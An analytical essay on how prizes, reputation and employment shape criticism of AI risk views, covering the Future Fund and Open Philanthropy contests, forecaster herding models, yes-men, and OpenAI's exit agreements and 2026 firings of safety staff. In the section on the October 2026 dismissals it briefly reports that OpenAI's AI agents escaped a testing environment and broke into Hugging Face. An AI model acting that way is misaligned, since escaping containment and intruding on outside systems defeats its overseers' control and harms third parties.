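If one side is short of arguments, a funder can offer to pay for more. In September 2022 the Future Fund, which gave away money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced prizes for work that changed its mind about AI. It said its spending rested on hard judgements that outsiders had not examined enough, and that an error could waste hundreds of millions of dollars. Nick Beckstead, who wrote the announcement, supplied the starting probabilities. The announcement used AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean roughly AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less.

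| Claim | Starting probability | Moved to this, $500,000 | Moved to this, $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe through loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

Smaller prizes, from $15,000 to $200,000, could go to useful work that didn't cross any threshold. To check the fund's own bias, a panel of superforecasters, people with a proven record in scored forecasting tournaments, would review some entries and could recommend a prize of $200,000 or more for an essay the fund had wrongly passed over. The fund acknowledged that their record covers shorter-term events and called them "a lay jury".

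The thresholds gave entrants a reason to leave things out, as one commenter noticed. Suppose a researcher has two findings. One divides the odds of catastrophe by 2.5 and the other doubles them. Starting from 15%, which is odds of 15 to 85:

Publish only the reassuring finding: (15/85) ÷ 2.5 = 0.071, or 6.6%  
Publish both: (15/85) × 2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.141, or 12.4%

The one-sided essay wins $500,000, while the complete one crosses no threshold. The commenter suggested paying in proportion to the shift instead. Paying for the net shift would still favour the one-sided essay, which moves the fund by 8.4 points, compared with 2.6 for the complete one. Paying separately for each movement would reward disclosing both findings, but it would also pay someone to publish a clever mistake and then correct it. Another commenter defended large thresholds, arguing that a shift a tenth of the size changes about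 a tenth as many decisions and improves each by about a tenth as much, so it is worth only a hundredth as much to the funder.

All these schemes pay for changing the judges' views, and a panel can move away from the truth as easily as towards it. An entrant who wants only the money should look for whatever argument will shift these judges furthest without their noticing a flaw. If the judges have a probability *q* of finding the flaw, a flawed essay that would otherwise cross the first threshold has an expected prize of $500,000 × (1 − *q*), while a sound essay that moves them too little gets at most a smaller prize. So the prize rewards truth only as far as the judges can recognise error. Adding a jury of superforecasters helps if they catch different errors, but their verdict still depends on whether the essay persuaded them.

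The Future Fund reasonably answered that it wanted information that would change its decisions and could hardly avoid paying for changed beliefs. Entrants had a more practical complaint. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, began writing a case for higher risk but felt stuck without knowing what Beckstead's view depended on. Guy Raveh objected to a very large prize for changing one person's mind rather than persuading many people. Sempere wanted to read people's real reasons for their probabilities, rather than the reasons they think others will find most convincing.

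The prize was also unlikely to bring back the sceptics who had left. The fund hoped to test whether experts who found the subject silly could easily explain its errors. The blogger nostalgebraist thought these experts had the least reason to enter, because they disagreed with the fund on so many points and doubted that anything would persuade it. Open Philanthropy, another large funder of AI safety work, had already asked outside experts to review its reports. One of them, the economist Dietrich Vollrath, put the probability of explosive economic growth at "Like 0% low". Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, nevertheless came out of the exercise more convinced that this could be the most important century. Tom Davidson, who wrote the growth report, replied that each review had received a published response and that several were more favourable than nostalgebraist implied.

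Nobody found out how well the prize would have worked. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, the fund's team resigned, and Beckstead wrote that payment now seemed very unlikely.

### The contest that did pay

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) ran a smaller successor. In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) asked for essays that "influence our views" on AGI by 2043 or on catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. Open Philanthropy (2023) dropped the thresholds and offered six prizes totaling $225,000. Judges gave 67% of the weight to considerations that changed their beliefs and 33% to clarifying concepts, so an essay could win without changing anyone's central estimate.

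The funder kept the panel anonymous so that entrants would not tailor their entries to one person's beliefs. It did publish the range of the panel's estimates, from about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043 and from about 5% to 50% for catastrophe, and pointed to its own reports as a guide to the panel's views. Anonymity makes flattery harder, but it also worsens Habryka's problem, because an honest entrant can't tell which of the panel's doubts to address.

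According to *Open Philanthropy*, an archive of posts from the blog Astral Codex Ten, the forecasting company Manifold opened a market for betting on who would win the contest's prizes. An essay's price would reflect its chance of pleasing the judges, and its accuracy would matter only to the extent that the judges could detect it.

Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 submissions. The winners were:

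| Prize | Winner | Main claim or method |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Interest rates show that markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution is no evidence that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead |
| $37,500 | David Wheaton | AI that hides its real goals during training is less than 1% likely by default |
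| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Estimates the risk from classes of comparable cases |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI trained to imitate people is probably safe for humanity |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Combines survey forecasts in a way that takes account of their uncertainty |

A separate $75,000 went to the organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise on threats to humanity.

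Schukraft agreed that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the funder was, and found this unsurprising because the funder was looking for challenges to its views. But an essay arguing for a 90% risk would also have challenged a panel whose highest estimate was about 50%. If the judges had not cared about direction, the chance that all six winners would be sceptical was 1.6% if half the entries were sceptical, and 53% if 90% were. The announcement does not give the share of sceptical entries. Sempere's selection effect suggests another explanation. People who work on AI risk have already heard the best arguments for worry, so an argument that is new to them will more often come from the neglected side. A prize for novelty would then favour sceptics whether or not they were right.

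When a reader asked whether the funder was now less worried, Schukraft replied that the winning essays had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". Some had won partly by clearly stating a position the judges rejected. The contest therefore rewarded pure persuasion less than its 67% criterion suggests, but this also makes the results hard to use. Mowshowitz complained that readers could not tell which points had impressed the judges and which had failed, and he expected most of the effort to go to waste.

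Rebuttals fared worse than new arguments. Mowshowitz had published a reply to the interest-rate essay but never thought to enter it, which he regretted when the essay won. Matthew Barnett doubted that rates would necessarily rise as investors came to expect transformative AI, since their eagerness to invest could lower rates. Ted Sanders defended the essay, saying that the opinion of people with money at stake is at least some evidence. Jaime Sevilla objected that Bates's essay treated the forecasts for each stage of a catastrophe as independent. A commenter on the early notice from Open Philanthropy (2022) had proposed letting entrants answer criticisms from anonymous reviewers before the final decision. The published rules did not include such an exchange, though it would have made the judges more likely to catch an error.

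In December 2025 the contest came up in a larger dispute about the funder. Yudkowsky (2025), who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, accused the funder in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* of letting its spending be controlled by estimates that put AGI too far off and the danger too low. A comment on the post's LessWrong copy added that the contest had "predictably" given all its money to essays arguing for longer timelines and lower risk, and that reality had gone the other way. On this account, the funder rewarded a comfortable kind of criticism, which told it to go further in the direction it already leaned. Another participant replied that most of the funder's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at short timelines and high risk.

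The commenter titotal objected to Yudkowsky that nobody can yet call either estimate bad, because neither AGI nor ruin has happened. There is now at least indirect evidence about timelines. A participant in the LessWrong thread pointed out that most of the world, including superforecasters, had badly underestimated AI progress in the 2020s, which counts against the longer forecasts. The contest's question about AGI will resolve by 2043, if people can agree on what counts. But faster progress does little to show whether Pope and Wheaton were wrong about how AI systems develop and what goals they acquire.

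## When does it pay to be a contrarian?

All six winners of Open Philanthropy's contest were more sceptical of AI risk than the funder that paid them. Advisers whose claims nobody can check usually gain by saying what their audience expects, but some build careers on saying the opposite. Economists call this anti-herding, which means contradicting the common view more often than one's own evidence justifies.

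### Boldness as a sign of ability

Whether contrarianism is rewarded depends largely on what advisers know about their own ability. In the model in *Herding over the career* (Avery and Chevalier 1999), managers with no private knowledge of their ability follow the herd, while those who know enough about it go against the herd even when that is inefficient. In *Anti-herding and strategic consultation* (Levy 2004), decision makers who worry about their careers likewise contradict both the prior and other people's recommendations too often.

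The two-signal model of Ottaviani and Sørensen shows why, once advisers know how good they are. Suppose half of all advisers are able and get evidence that is right 90% of the time, while the other half get evidence that is right 60% of the time. Readers put the chance that a plan will fail at 75%. After seeing evidence in the plan's favour, the two kinds of adviser put the chance of failure at:

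Able: (0.75 × 0.1) / (0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9) = 25%  
Less able: (0.75 × 0.4) / (0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6) = 67%

If everyone simply predicted what they thought more likely, only able advisers would ever predict success. Predicting success would then prove an adviser able, even if the plan later failed, and every less able adviser would want to do it. In equilibrium, able advisers with favourable evidence always report it, and less able ones with the same evidence report it some of the time. With these figures they do so about 66% of the time if readers always learn the outcome. Readers who began at 50% then believe that an adviser is able with the following probabilities:

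| | Plan works | Plan fails |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser predicted success | 69% | 27% |
| Adviser predicted failure | 14% | 55% |

An adviser who is wrong alone keeps more reputation than one who is wrong along with everybody else, because making the unexpected prediction is itself a sign of ability. This can lead an able adviser to predict the outcome they think less likely. If readers are 95% sure of failure, an able adviser with favourable evidence predicts success despite putting the chance of failure at 68%.

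Advisers who state a date or a probability face a similar temptation. Good evidence moves people further from the common view, so able advisers hold extreme beliefs more often. Suppose readers expect AI to automate AI research in 2030, with a standard deviation of four years. Suppose also that a well-informed adviser's evidence deserves three times as much weight as that prior, and a poorly informed adviser's deserves a third as much. Readers start out giving a 50% chance that the adviser is well informed, and they assume the stated date is the adviser's real estimate. Before any outcome is known, a forecast of 2030 lowers that chance to 37%, while a forecast of 2034 raises it to 69% and one of 2037 raises it to 97%.

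Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that in this bell-shaped case an adviser whose readers expect an honest estimate wants to exaggerate it, even though those readers will eventually see the outcome. They point to an earlier model by Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole in which the audience never sees the outcome and exaggeration persists. Rational readers allow for the exaggeration and are right on average, but they can no longer tell exactly what the adviser thinks.

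Writers on AI strategy seldom know how good their judgment is, which should make them cautious. But someone who merely feels sure of their insight has the same incentive to be a contrarian as someone who really has it.

Anti-herding also affects the people who advise a contrarian. Levy finds that some decision makers avoid consulting advisers even when advice is free. Advisers who care only about the outcome may slant their recommendations because they expect the decision maker to overreact against their advice. An outside evaluator who expects a chief executive to play down warnings to look independent might overstate a danger so that the executive takes it about as seriously as it deserves.

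### Making a rival look worse

*Herding and anti-herding* (Effinger and Polborn, 2001) assumes that an expert is worth most as the only smart one. If that is valuable enough, the second expert to speak always opposes the first. Readers who understand this learn nothing about the plan from the second opinion, since the second expert would have opposed any first opinion. Rivalry alone doesn't produce contrarians. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that caring about one's standing relative to other experts changes nothing if the audience always learns the truth, the experts' errors are independent, and their payoffs take a standard form, which excludes contests where the expert with the best reputation takes everything.

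An expert who is already ahead has another reason to disagree, according to Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez (2023), in *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage*. Suppose readers think there is an 80% chance that a famous critic always knows the truth and a 40% chance that a newcomer does. Anyone who doesn't always know it gets evidence that is right 70% of the time. Both speak at once, readers expect honesty, and nobody ever learns the truth. Readers' beliefs then become:

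| | Famous critic | Newcomer | Critic's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say the same | 84% | 48% | 64% |
| They disagree | 66% | 11% | 86% |

Disagreement damages both reputations, but the newcomer's suffers far more because readers assume the famous critic is probably right. Contradicting the newcomer therefore benefits a critic who cares about relative reputation (the last column). Better evidence can strengthen this incentive, because it helps the critic guess what the newcomer will say. The newcomer does best by reporting honestly, and so does the critic when feedback is likely enough. If the two start with equal reputations, both are honest as long as there is any chance of feedback.

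### Forecasters who live by publicity

Economic forecasters are a better test of these ideas than AI strategists, because their predictions can be checked every year. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) assume that all forecasters have the same information and agree on the probabilities. In their model, clients who rely heavily on forecasts track each forecaster's accuracy, while occasional users go to whoever did best last time. Forecasters who name the same winning figure share the publicity.

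Take the extreme case in which publicity is all that counts. Twenty forecasters agree that one outcome has an 80% chance, and 19 of them have named it. The twentieth can expect:

Joining the 19: 0.8 / 20 = 4% of the prize  
Standing alone: 0.2 / 1 = 20% of the prize

When the other 19 forecasters name the likely outcome, the twentieth should predict the unlikely one, even though they think it probably won't happen. Others gain by following until 16 forecasters name the likely outcome and four name the unlikely one, at which point each can expect 5% of the reward. All 20 agree on the probabilities, so the four dissenters haven't found evidence the others missed. The split is still informative, because the share of forecasters naming each outcome matches its probability.

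A penalty for error weakens the incentive to disagree with the majority. If a wrong prediction costs a forecaster a fraction *c* of the prize, joining the majority is worth 0.04 − 0.2*c* and standing alone is worth 0.20 − 0.8*c*, so the twentieth forecaster joins the majority once *c* is above about 27%. Forecasters whose employers care most about publicity presumably face the smallest penalties for error, so they should stray furthest from the consensus.

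Laster and colleagues tested this with 1,197 forecasts of the coming year's American economic growth, which 129 firms published in the December issues of a newsletter between 1976 and 1995. Industrial companies forecast mainly for their own planning, while independent forecasters need attention to win clients. The independents' forecasts were on average 0.82 percentage points from the consensus, compared with 0.37 for the industrial companies. Banks also stayed fairly close to the consensus. The type of employer explained 10% of the variation in distance from the consensus but less than 1% of the variation in direction, so the independents were not systematically more pessimistic or optimistic.

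The independents also made the largest errors. The consensus forecast was more accurate than all but one of the 38 firms with long records. Four firms beat it in the first half of the period, but none of them did in the second. Still, the press often celebrates the best forecaster while seldom embarrassing the worst. When the economist Laurence Meyer was being considered for a seat on the Federal Reserve Board in 1996, newspapers recalled that his firm had twice produced the newsletter's top forecast.

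These figures can't show that anyone deliberately skewed a forecast. Bold people may prefer to work for themselves, and other economists had suggested that forecasters neglect the consensus because they are sincerely overconfident. Researchers also seldom know what forecasters had heard about the consensus. *Do forecasters really care about consensus?* examines an Israeli survey of companies' inflation forecasts that controlled what participants learned about the consensus. The study found significant anti-herding, which faded as inflation fell. Mitchell and Pearce examined interest-rate and exchange-rate forecasts by the *Wall Street Journal*'s panel of economists and also found signs that independent forecasters make more radical predictions than those at financial institutions.

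Ashiya (2009), in *Strategic Bias and Professional Affiliations of Macroeconomic Forecasters*, objected that Laster and colleagues had tested only half of their theory, which predicts that publicity seekers will be less accurate as well as more extreme. Ashiya tested both predictions on 26 years of growth forecasts from 53 Japanese institutions. Research institutes, which gain most from publicity, made the forecasts furthest from the average. Their errors were also the largest, though not by a statistically significant margin. Trading companies, which forecast for internal use, stayed closest to the average in their year-ahead forecasts and made significantly smaller errors.

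Ashiya also checked whether bold forecasts come from better forecasters. Forecasts further from the average tended to have larger errors, and this relationship did not reverse within any type of institution. Readers who took boldness as a sign of ability would therefore have tended to choose the less accurate forecasters in this group.

### When the prize is attention

In the publicity model, a contrarian still has to be right occasionally. Laster and colleagues mention an alternative, the "Rolodex hypothesis", named after the card index in which journalists once kept their contacts. It holds that extreme forecasters get publicity whether or not they turn out to be right, because people who want a range of views know whom to call.

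Suppose a broadcaster gives half its airtime to each side, and the forecasters on each side share that half equally. If 19 of the 20 forecasters take one side, the last one gets 0.5 / 20 = 2.5% of the airtime by joining them and 50% by opposing them. Forecasters on the larger side gain by switching until each side has ten. They would switch even if all 20 thought one outcome was 99% likely, so the audience can no longer infer anything about the probabilities from the number of forecasters on each side.

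AI strategy is closer to this case than to the annual growth forecast. An editor who wants a debate about AI catastrophe needs somebody who expects it and somebody who doesn't, and will need both again next year because nothing has settled the question. The Rolodex hypothesis predicts that attention seekers will stay on the same side year after year. Most prominent voices on AI risk have stayed on the same side, but people with a sincere view on an unresolved question would do that too, so the hypothesis is hard to test here.

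### Whose consensus?

Growth forecasters have one published consensus to depart from, but a claim about AI catastrophe can contradict one audience's view while agreeing with another's. Suppose, for illustration, that a typical member of the public puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and a typical member of an AI safety group puts it at 70%. A speaker who says 90% is 85 points from the public but only 20 from the group, and so looks contrarian mainly to the public. A speaker who says 10% looks contrarian mainly to the group, because that estimate is 60 points from the group's and only 5 from the public's.

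A speaker can be rewarded both for shocking one audience and for agreeing with another. An author who tells the public that AI will almost certainly kill everyone may get attention for the shocking claim and approval from colleagues who already believe it. An investor who ridicules such fears can likewise shock the safety community while pleasing business partners. To judge whether dissent hurts the speaker, a reader can find out who pays, hires and befriends them, and compare the claim with what those people think.

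People can also conform by giving moderate-looking numbers. In the discussion of Sempere's essay, one participant noticed that many people put the risk at about 5%. The participant argued that with so much uncertainty, honest estimates should differ by orders of magnitude, yet hardly anyone says 0.1% or 0.001%. Perhaps 5% had become a way to say that catastrophe can't be ruled out. If so, it would take more nerve in that community to say 0.1% than 30%, though most outsiders would find 0.1% less surprising.

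### Exaggerating to beat the discount

Listeners who discount risk estimates, as the 80,000 Hours employee does, give speakers a reason to inflate them. If listeners halve every number, a speaker who believes the risk is 40% has to say 80% to convince them of it, because saying 40% would leave them believing 20%.

Exaggeration is limited because nobody can claim a probability above 100%. Listeners who halve every claim will therefore never go above 50%. If they notice the inflation and start dividing by four, anyone who wants them to believe 25% or more has to say 100%. Speakers who privately believe 30% and 90% would then both say 100%, and listeners would lose the information they were trying to protect.

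The same thing can happen with reassurance. If the public doubles every risk estimate from an AI company, an executive who honestly says 10% leaves people believing 20%. To get them to believe 10%, the executive has to say 5%.

One commenter on Sempere's essay saw nobody acting on this incentive, but strategic exaggeration would be hard to see because nobody publishes their private estimate beside their public one. Still, a strategic speaker would give higher figures to sceptical outsiders than to trusting colleagues, and would avoid bets at the stated odds. Someone who tells the public 80% and gives the same figure to colleagues who take it at face value is probably not inflating it. Without such comparisons, listeners have little basis for deciding how much to discount a claim, and discounting everyone equally penalises honest speakers most.

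### Paying for dissent

Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and its donors have paid for much of the research on AI risk. In June 2022 its members announced a contest for criticism of the movement, with $100,000 in prizes. The judges would consider how much an entry changed their minds about something important. They also wanted novel criticism, so the arithmetic of the 20 forecasters applies here too. If the movement's worst fault is obvious, many entrants will describe it and few can win with it, so an ambitious entrant should look for a lesser fault that nobody else has noticed.

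Mowshowitz complained that the rules welcomed criticism from people who accepted the movement's basic assumptions but discouraged criticism of the assumptions themselves. Scott Alexander, a blogger and psychiatrist, replied in *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism* (2022) that communities often enjoy sweeping attacks on their foundations. Psychiatrists will listen politely, even approvingly, to a speaker who says that their whole profession serves the drug companies or ignores the social causes of illness. They are much less comfortable with a specific claim that something they do is wrong. Alexander thought specific criticism was also more useful.

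A critic who accuses a whole community of arrogance or narrow-mindedness spreads the blame so widely that no individual has to change anything. Members can show their open-mindedness by applauding, so the critic appears to defy the community while giving it something it likes. A critic who makes a specific criticism names a decision, and often the person who made it. Specific criticism is also easier to check, since an economist can find out whether a charity evaluator's model leaves out an important cost, but nobody can settle whether a movement is too sure of itself.

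Alexander offered this as an observation without measuring it, and the contest's results, announced that October, only partly fit it. Of the 341 entries, 31 shared $120,000. The top prizes went to detailed technical work: a critique of how the charity evaluator GiveWell models cost-effectiveness, and a review of a report that used comparisons with biology to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. So the judges did not simply reward the sweeping attacks that Alexander expected a community to enjoy. But both winners largely used the movement's own methods, which is consistent with Mowshowitz's complaint.

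FTX collapsed about six weeks after the results came out. Entrants could hardly have known about the fraud, but they could have known how heavily the movement relied on the fortune of FTX's founders. Neither top prize went to a criticism of that reliance.

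## What does loyalty do to criticism from inside an organisation?

A manager who dislikes an employee's report can hold back a promotion or fire the employee, while a contest judge who dislikes an essay can only withhold a prize. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that a manager's power over rewards can make employees conform to the manager's opinion even when the manager would rather hear the truth.

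### How a reward for effort becomes a reward for agreement

Suppose a manager at an AI company wants to know how many months of testing a new model needs, and nobody will ever learn the right answer. The manager has a rough impression and asks an employee to investigate. Investigating properly takes hard work that the manager can't observe, so the manager can judge the employee's answer only by comparing it with that rough impression.

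At first this works. Say that the manager's impression is typically off by two months, a careful employee's answer by one month and a careless employee's by three (these are standard deviations, and the errors are independent). The average squared gap between employee and manager is then:

Careful employee: 1² + 2² = 5  
Careless employee: 3² + 2² = 13

A bonus for coming close to the manager's figure therefore rewards careful work, even though the manager knows less than a careful employee does. But an employee who can guess the manager's figure can earn the bonus by repeating it without investigating, and the manager then learns nothing. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men*, a blog post on the model, adds that a manager with several employees can also reward each one for agreeing with the others. This gives them a reason to study one another's opinions as well as the manager's.

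Stronger incentives pull employees' reports further from their honest estimates. An employee who cares about accuracy might honestly estimate six months and guess that the manager has two in mind. Suppose the penalty for missing either figure is the square of the distance from it, and the bonus gives the manager's figure *w* times the weight of the honest one. The employee's best report is then (6 + 2*w*) / (1 + *w*), which is four months when *w* is 1, three when it is 3, and 2.4 when it is 9. A bigger bonus also makes it worth spending more time finding out what the manager thinks.

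A flat salary removes the reason to shade the answer, but it also removes a reason to work hard. The firm can still come out ahead. If the manager combines both estimates and gives more weight to the more accurate one, the remaining error is:

| Pay | What the employee does | Manager's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus, manager's view secret | Investigates carefully, reports honestly | 0.8 |
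| Flat salary | Investigates carelessly, reports honestly | 2.8 |
| Bonus, manager's view known | Repeats the manager's view | 4.0 |

With no employee the error would also be 4.0, so the firm in the last row gains no accuracy from the bonus it pays. Prendergast concludes that firms may do best to give up incentive pay to keep employees honest, and that employees' wish to conform is likely to make decisions more centralised. Checking on supervisors doesn't easily solve the problem. *Favoritism in Organizations* (Prendergast and Topel, 1993) lists the creation of yes men among the drawbacks of monitoring supervisors' decisions directly.

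The model seems wrong to predict that a boss who wants independent work will hide their opinion until the last moment. Overcoming Bias observes that bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear, and suggests that these bosses have bosses too, who would think less of a manager whose staff disagreed. A reader replied that in their workplaces it was more fashionable to disagree with management, partly because engineers like to look cleverer than "a suit". Those engineers had the contrarian's motive, and a technical company may well employ both contrarians and yes-men.

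*Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of 'Yes Men'* (2001) makes a free-market objection to Prendergast's paper. It argues that firms which rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the real problem lies in government, which gets no such feedback. This is a fair point about most of what AI companies sell. Customers soon find out whether a model writes good code, and an employee who warned that it didn't can point to sales figures. But customers can't find out whether a training run came close to disaster, or whether the company's plan for much more capable AI would work. A company could therefore get flattering advice about its strategy even if the advice about its products is honest.

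### The exit agreements of 2024

Former employees no longer need a promotion, so they should be freer to criticise, but OpenAI's exit agreements once discouraged this. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to disparage the company, and that people who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, refused to sign. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Within days OpenAI began telling former employees that it would not enforce these promises, and it dropped them from its exit papers.

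The clause and its withdrawal are documented. The idea that somebody wrote it to suppress safety warnings is only an inference, since other companies use similar terms to protect their reputations generally. Whatever its purpose, such a clause changes what outsiders can learn from a former employee's silence. Suppose 40% of the people who leave have a serious criticism. If half of these critics would normally speak up, the chance that a silent leaver has a criticism is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.60), or 25%. If only one critic in twenty will speak under the agreement, the chance is 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.60), or 39%. That is almost the same as the 40% rate among all leavers, so outsiders learn very little from the silence.

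In June 2024 current and former employees of leading AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to AI for Less Suffering, a website that catalogues claims about AI, the letter asked companies not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising concerns about risk. It also asked for an anonymous way to report such concerns and a culture that lets people take criticism to regulators and the public. Its last and most demanding request was that companies not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

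### The dismissals of October 2026

Two years later, a larger dispute centred on confidential information. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in the evaluator METR to investigate, and Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was METR's technical contact inside the company. Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Around the start of October OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

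OpenAI said the three employees it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It later told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said each had violated policies more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) quotes OpenAI's denial that it has ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. In the same statement, OpenAI praised the three for "their willingness to speak up and challenge ideas".

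Each of the three gave a different account of the reason they had heard:

| | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way Korbak communicated with METR | Talking to METR was the job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | Never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | Had access for recruiting, and had asked the IT department to remove it |

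On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They deny leaking a story about AI designs that are harder to monitor, and say the story undermined their own work. Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and Wang had reported the opened email within minutes. The three also write that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way. They worry more that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly. They ask OpenAI to reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

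Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three and cited its rules on information. They disagree about whether the three broke those rules, and outsiders can't check, because the company has published no details and the researchers' accounts rest on their own word. They also disagree about the motive. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", and OpenAI says the opposite. Both could be partly right if the company enforced a real rule more strictly against people it found troublesome.

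The fact that all three worked on safety is weak evidence of such a motive. Staff who deal with outside evaluators exchange sensitive information with outsiders more than most employees do, so they have more chances to break a rule about it. OpenAI's statement that it agrees with the letter's recommendations is also weak evidence, since the company had reason to say so whether or not it had that motive. A better test would compare OpenAI's treatment of the three with its treatment of employees who broke the same rules but had not raised concerns.

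The dismissals could silence other employees whatever the motive was. Suppose losing the job would cost an employee $1 million in pay and shares. If the employee thinks a conversation with an evaluator has a 0.01% chance of leading to dismissal, the expected cost is $100. If an unexplained dismissal raises that estimate to 1%, the expected cost is $10,000, and the employee may put off the conversation. Clear rules would lower the estimate even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. So far, the evidence for this fear is what Korbak and colleagues say about their former coworkers, and people who think a company has wronged them may overestimate how many others feel threatened.

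### Employees who speak up anyway

In July 2026 more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Employees would be unlikely to warn the public about AI like this if their companies were full of yes-men. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints one reader's estimate that the signatories made up 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. The signatories are probably not representative of staff at these companies, because the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people.

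The seniority of the signatories makes the letter weaker evidence of dissent. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed, and both companies endorsed the letter. Altman also said publicly that the world might have to pace AI development (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Once these views were known, a yes-man at either company could have signed without risk. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous in a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on the day of publication. Some may have feared their employers, but others may have wanted to avoid abuse from strangers, or attention of any kind.

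The letter's wording also made it easier to sign. It asks for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now, and it does not mention extinction. Mowshowitz thinks the letter struck the best available balance between saying more and attracting more signatures. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that expects advanced AI to be catastrophic by default, called the letter "softpedaling". A joint letter can include only what its least willing signatory will accept, so the text probably understates what some signatories believe.

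Some signatories said more under their own names. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", meaning a runaway process in which AI builds better AI. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, wrote that the world may urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. These statements are hard to explain as flattery of a company trying to build more capable AI. But Gao and Carroll both blame competition among companies and countries, which OpenAI's leaders also describe as a problem, and neither says here that OpenAI's own safety plan is failing.

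Employees have opposed their own companies' decisions too. Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their employers to resist American military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement that Anthropic had refused. Anyone can object to a military contract on principle without revealing secrets, but an employee who thinks the company's safeguards don't work usually needs confidential test results to make the case. Such criticism therefore carries the greatest risk of breaking a rule, and outsiders have the most trouble telling whether anyone is holding it back.

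### Leaving or staying

*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), published on the same day as the three researchers' letter, urges employees who care most about safety to resign. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, argues that safety teams are not slowing a dangerous race enough and that their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also doubts that governments will regulate AI in time, and does not believe that any company is ready to build it safely.

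Bengio concedes the first point in the argument for staying, that employees have far more information and resources than the public. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident depended on access that OpenAI granted and on employees who could explain the company's systems. Korbak and colleagues write that safety staff see risks before anyone else. Even after their dismissal, they urged former colleagues to "keep holding OpenAI to its mission".

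Resignations can weaken internal criticism more than the number of leavers suggests. Take the earlier example of a company of 100 with 30 dissenters, 20 of whom resign. Suppose a random panel of five employees reviews each new model, and a lone dissenter gives way but two will support each other and object:

Before the resignations: 47% of panels have at least two dissenters  
After the resignations: 12% of panels do

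The dissenters' share of staff falls by a little more than half, but the chance of an objection falls by three quarters. If the company replaces the leavers with people who don't share their doubts, the dissenters' share falls to 10% and the chance of an objection to about 8%.

This loss matters only if objections change decisions. If managers ignore the panel, a dissenter gives up little influence by leaving and may gain some outside. Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of "playing with our lives" (BNN Bloomberg, *‘They’re playing with our lives’*, 2026). NPR reports that his resignation drew lawmakers' attention. A resignation like this is stronger evidence of sincerity than an anonymous complaint, because the person gives up a well-paid job. It is not conclusive, since people leave for several reasons at once and a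 public warning can bring attention and new work.

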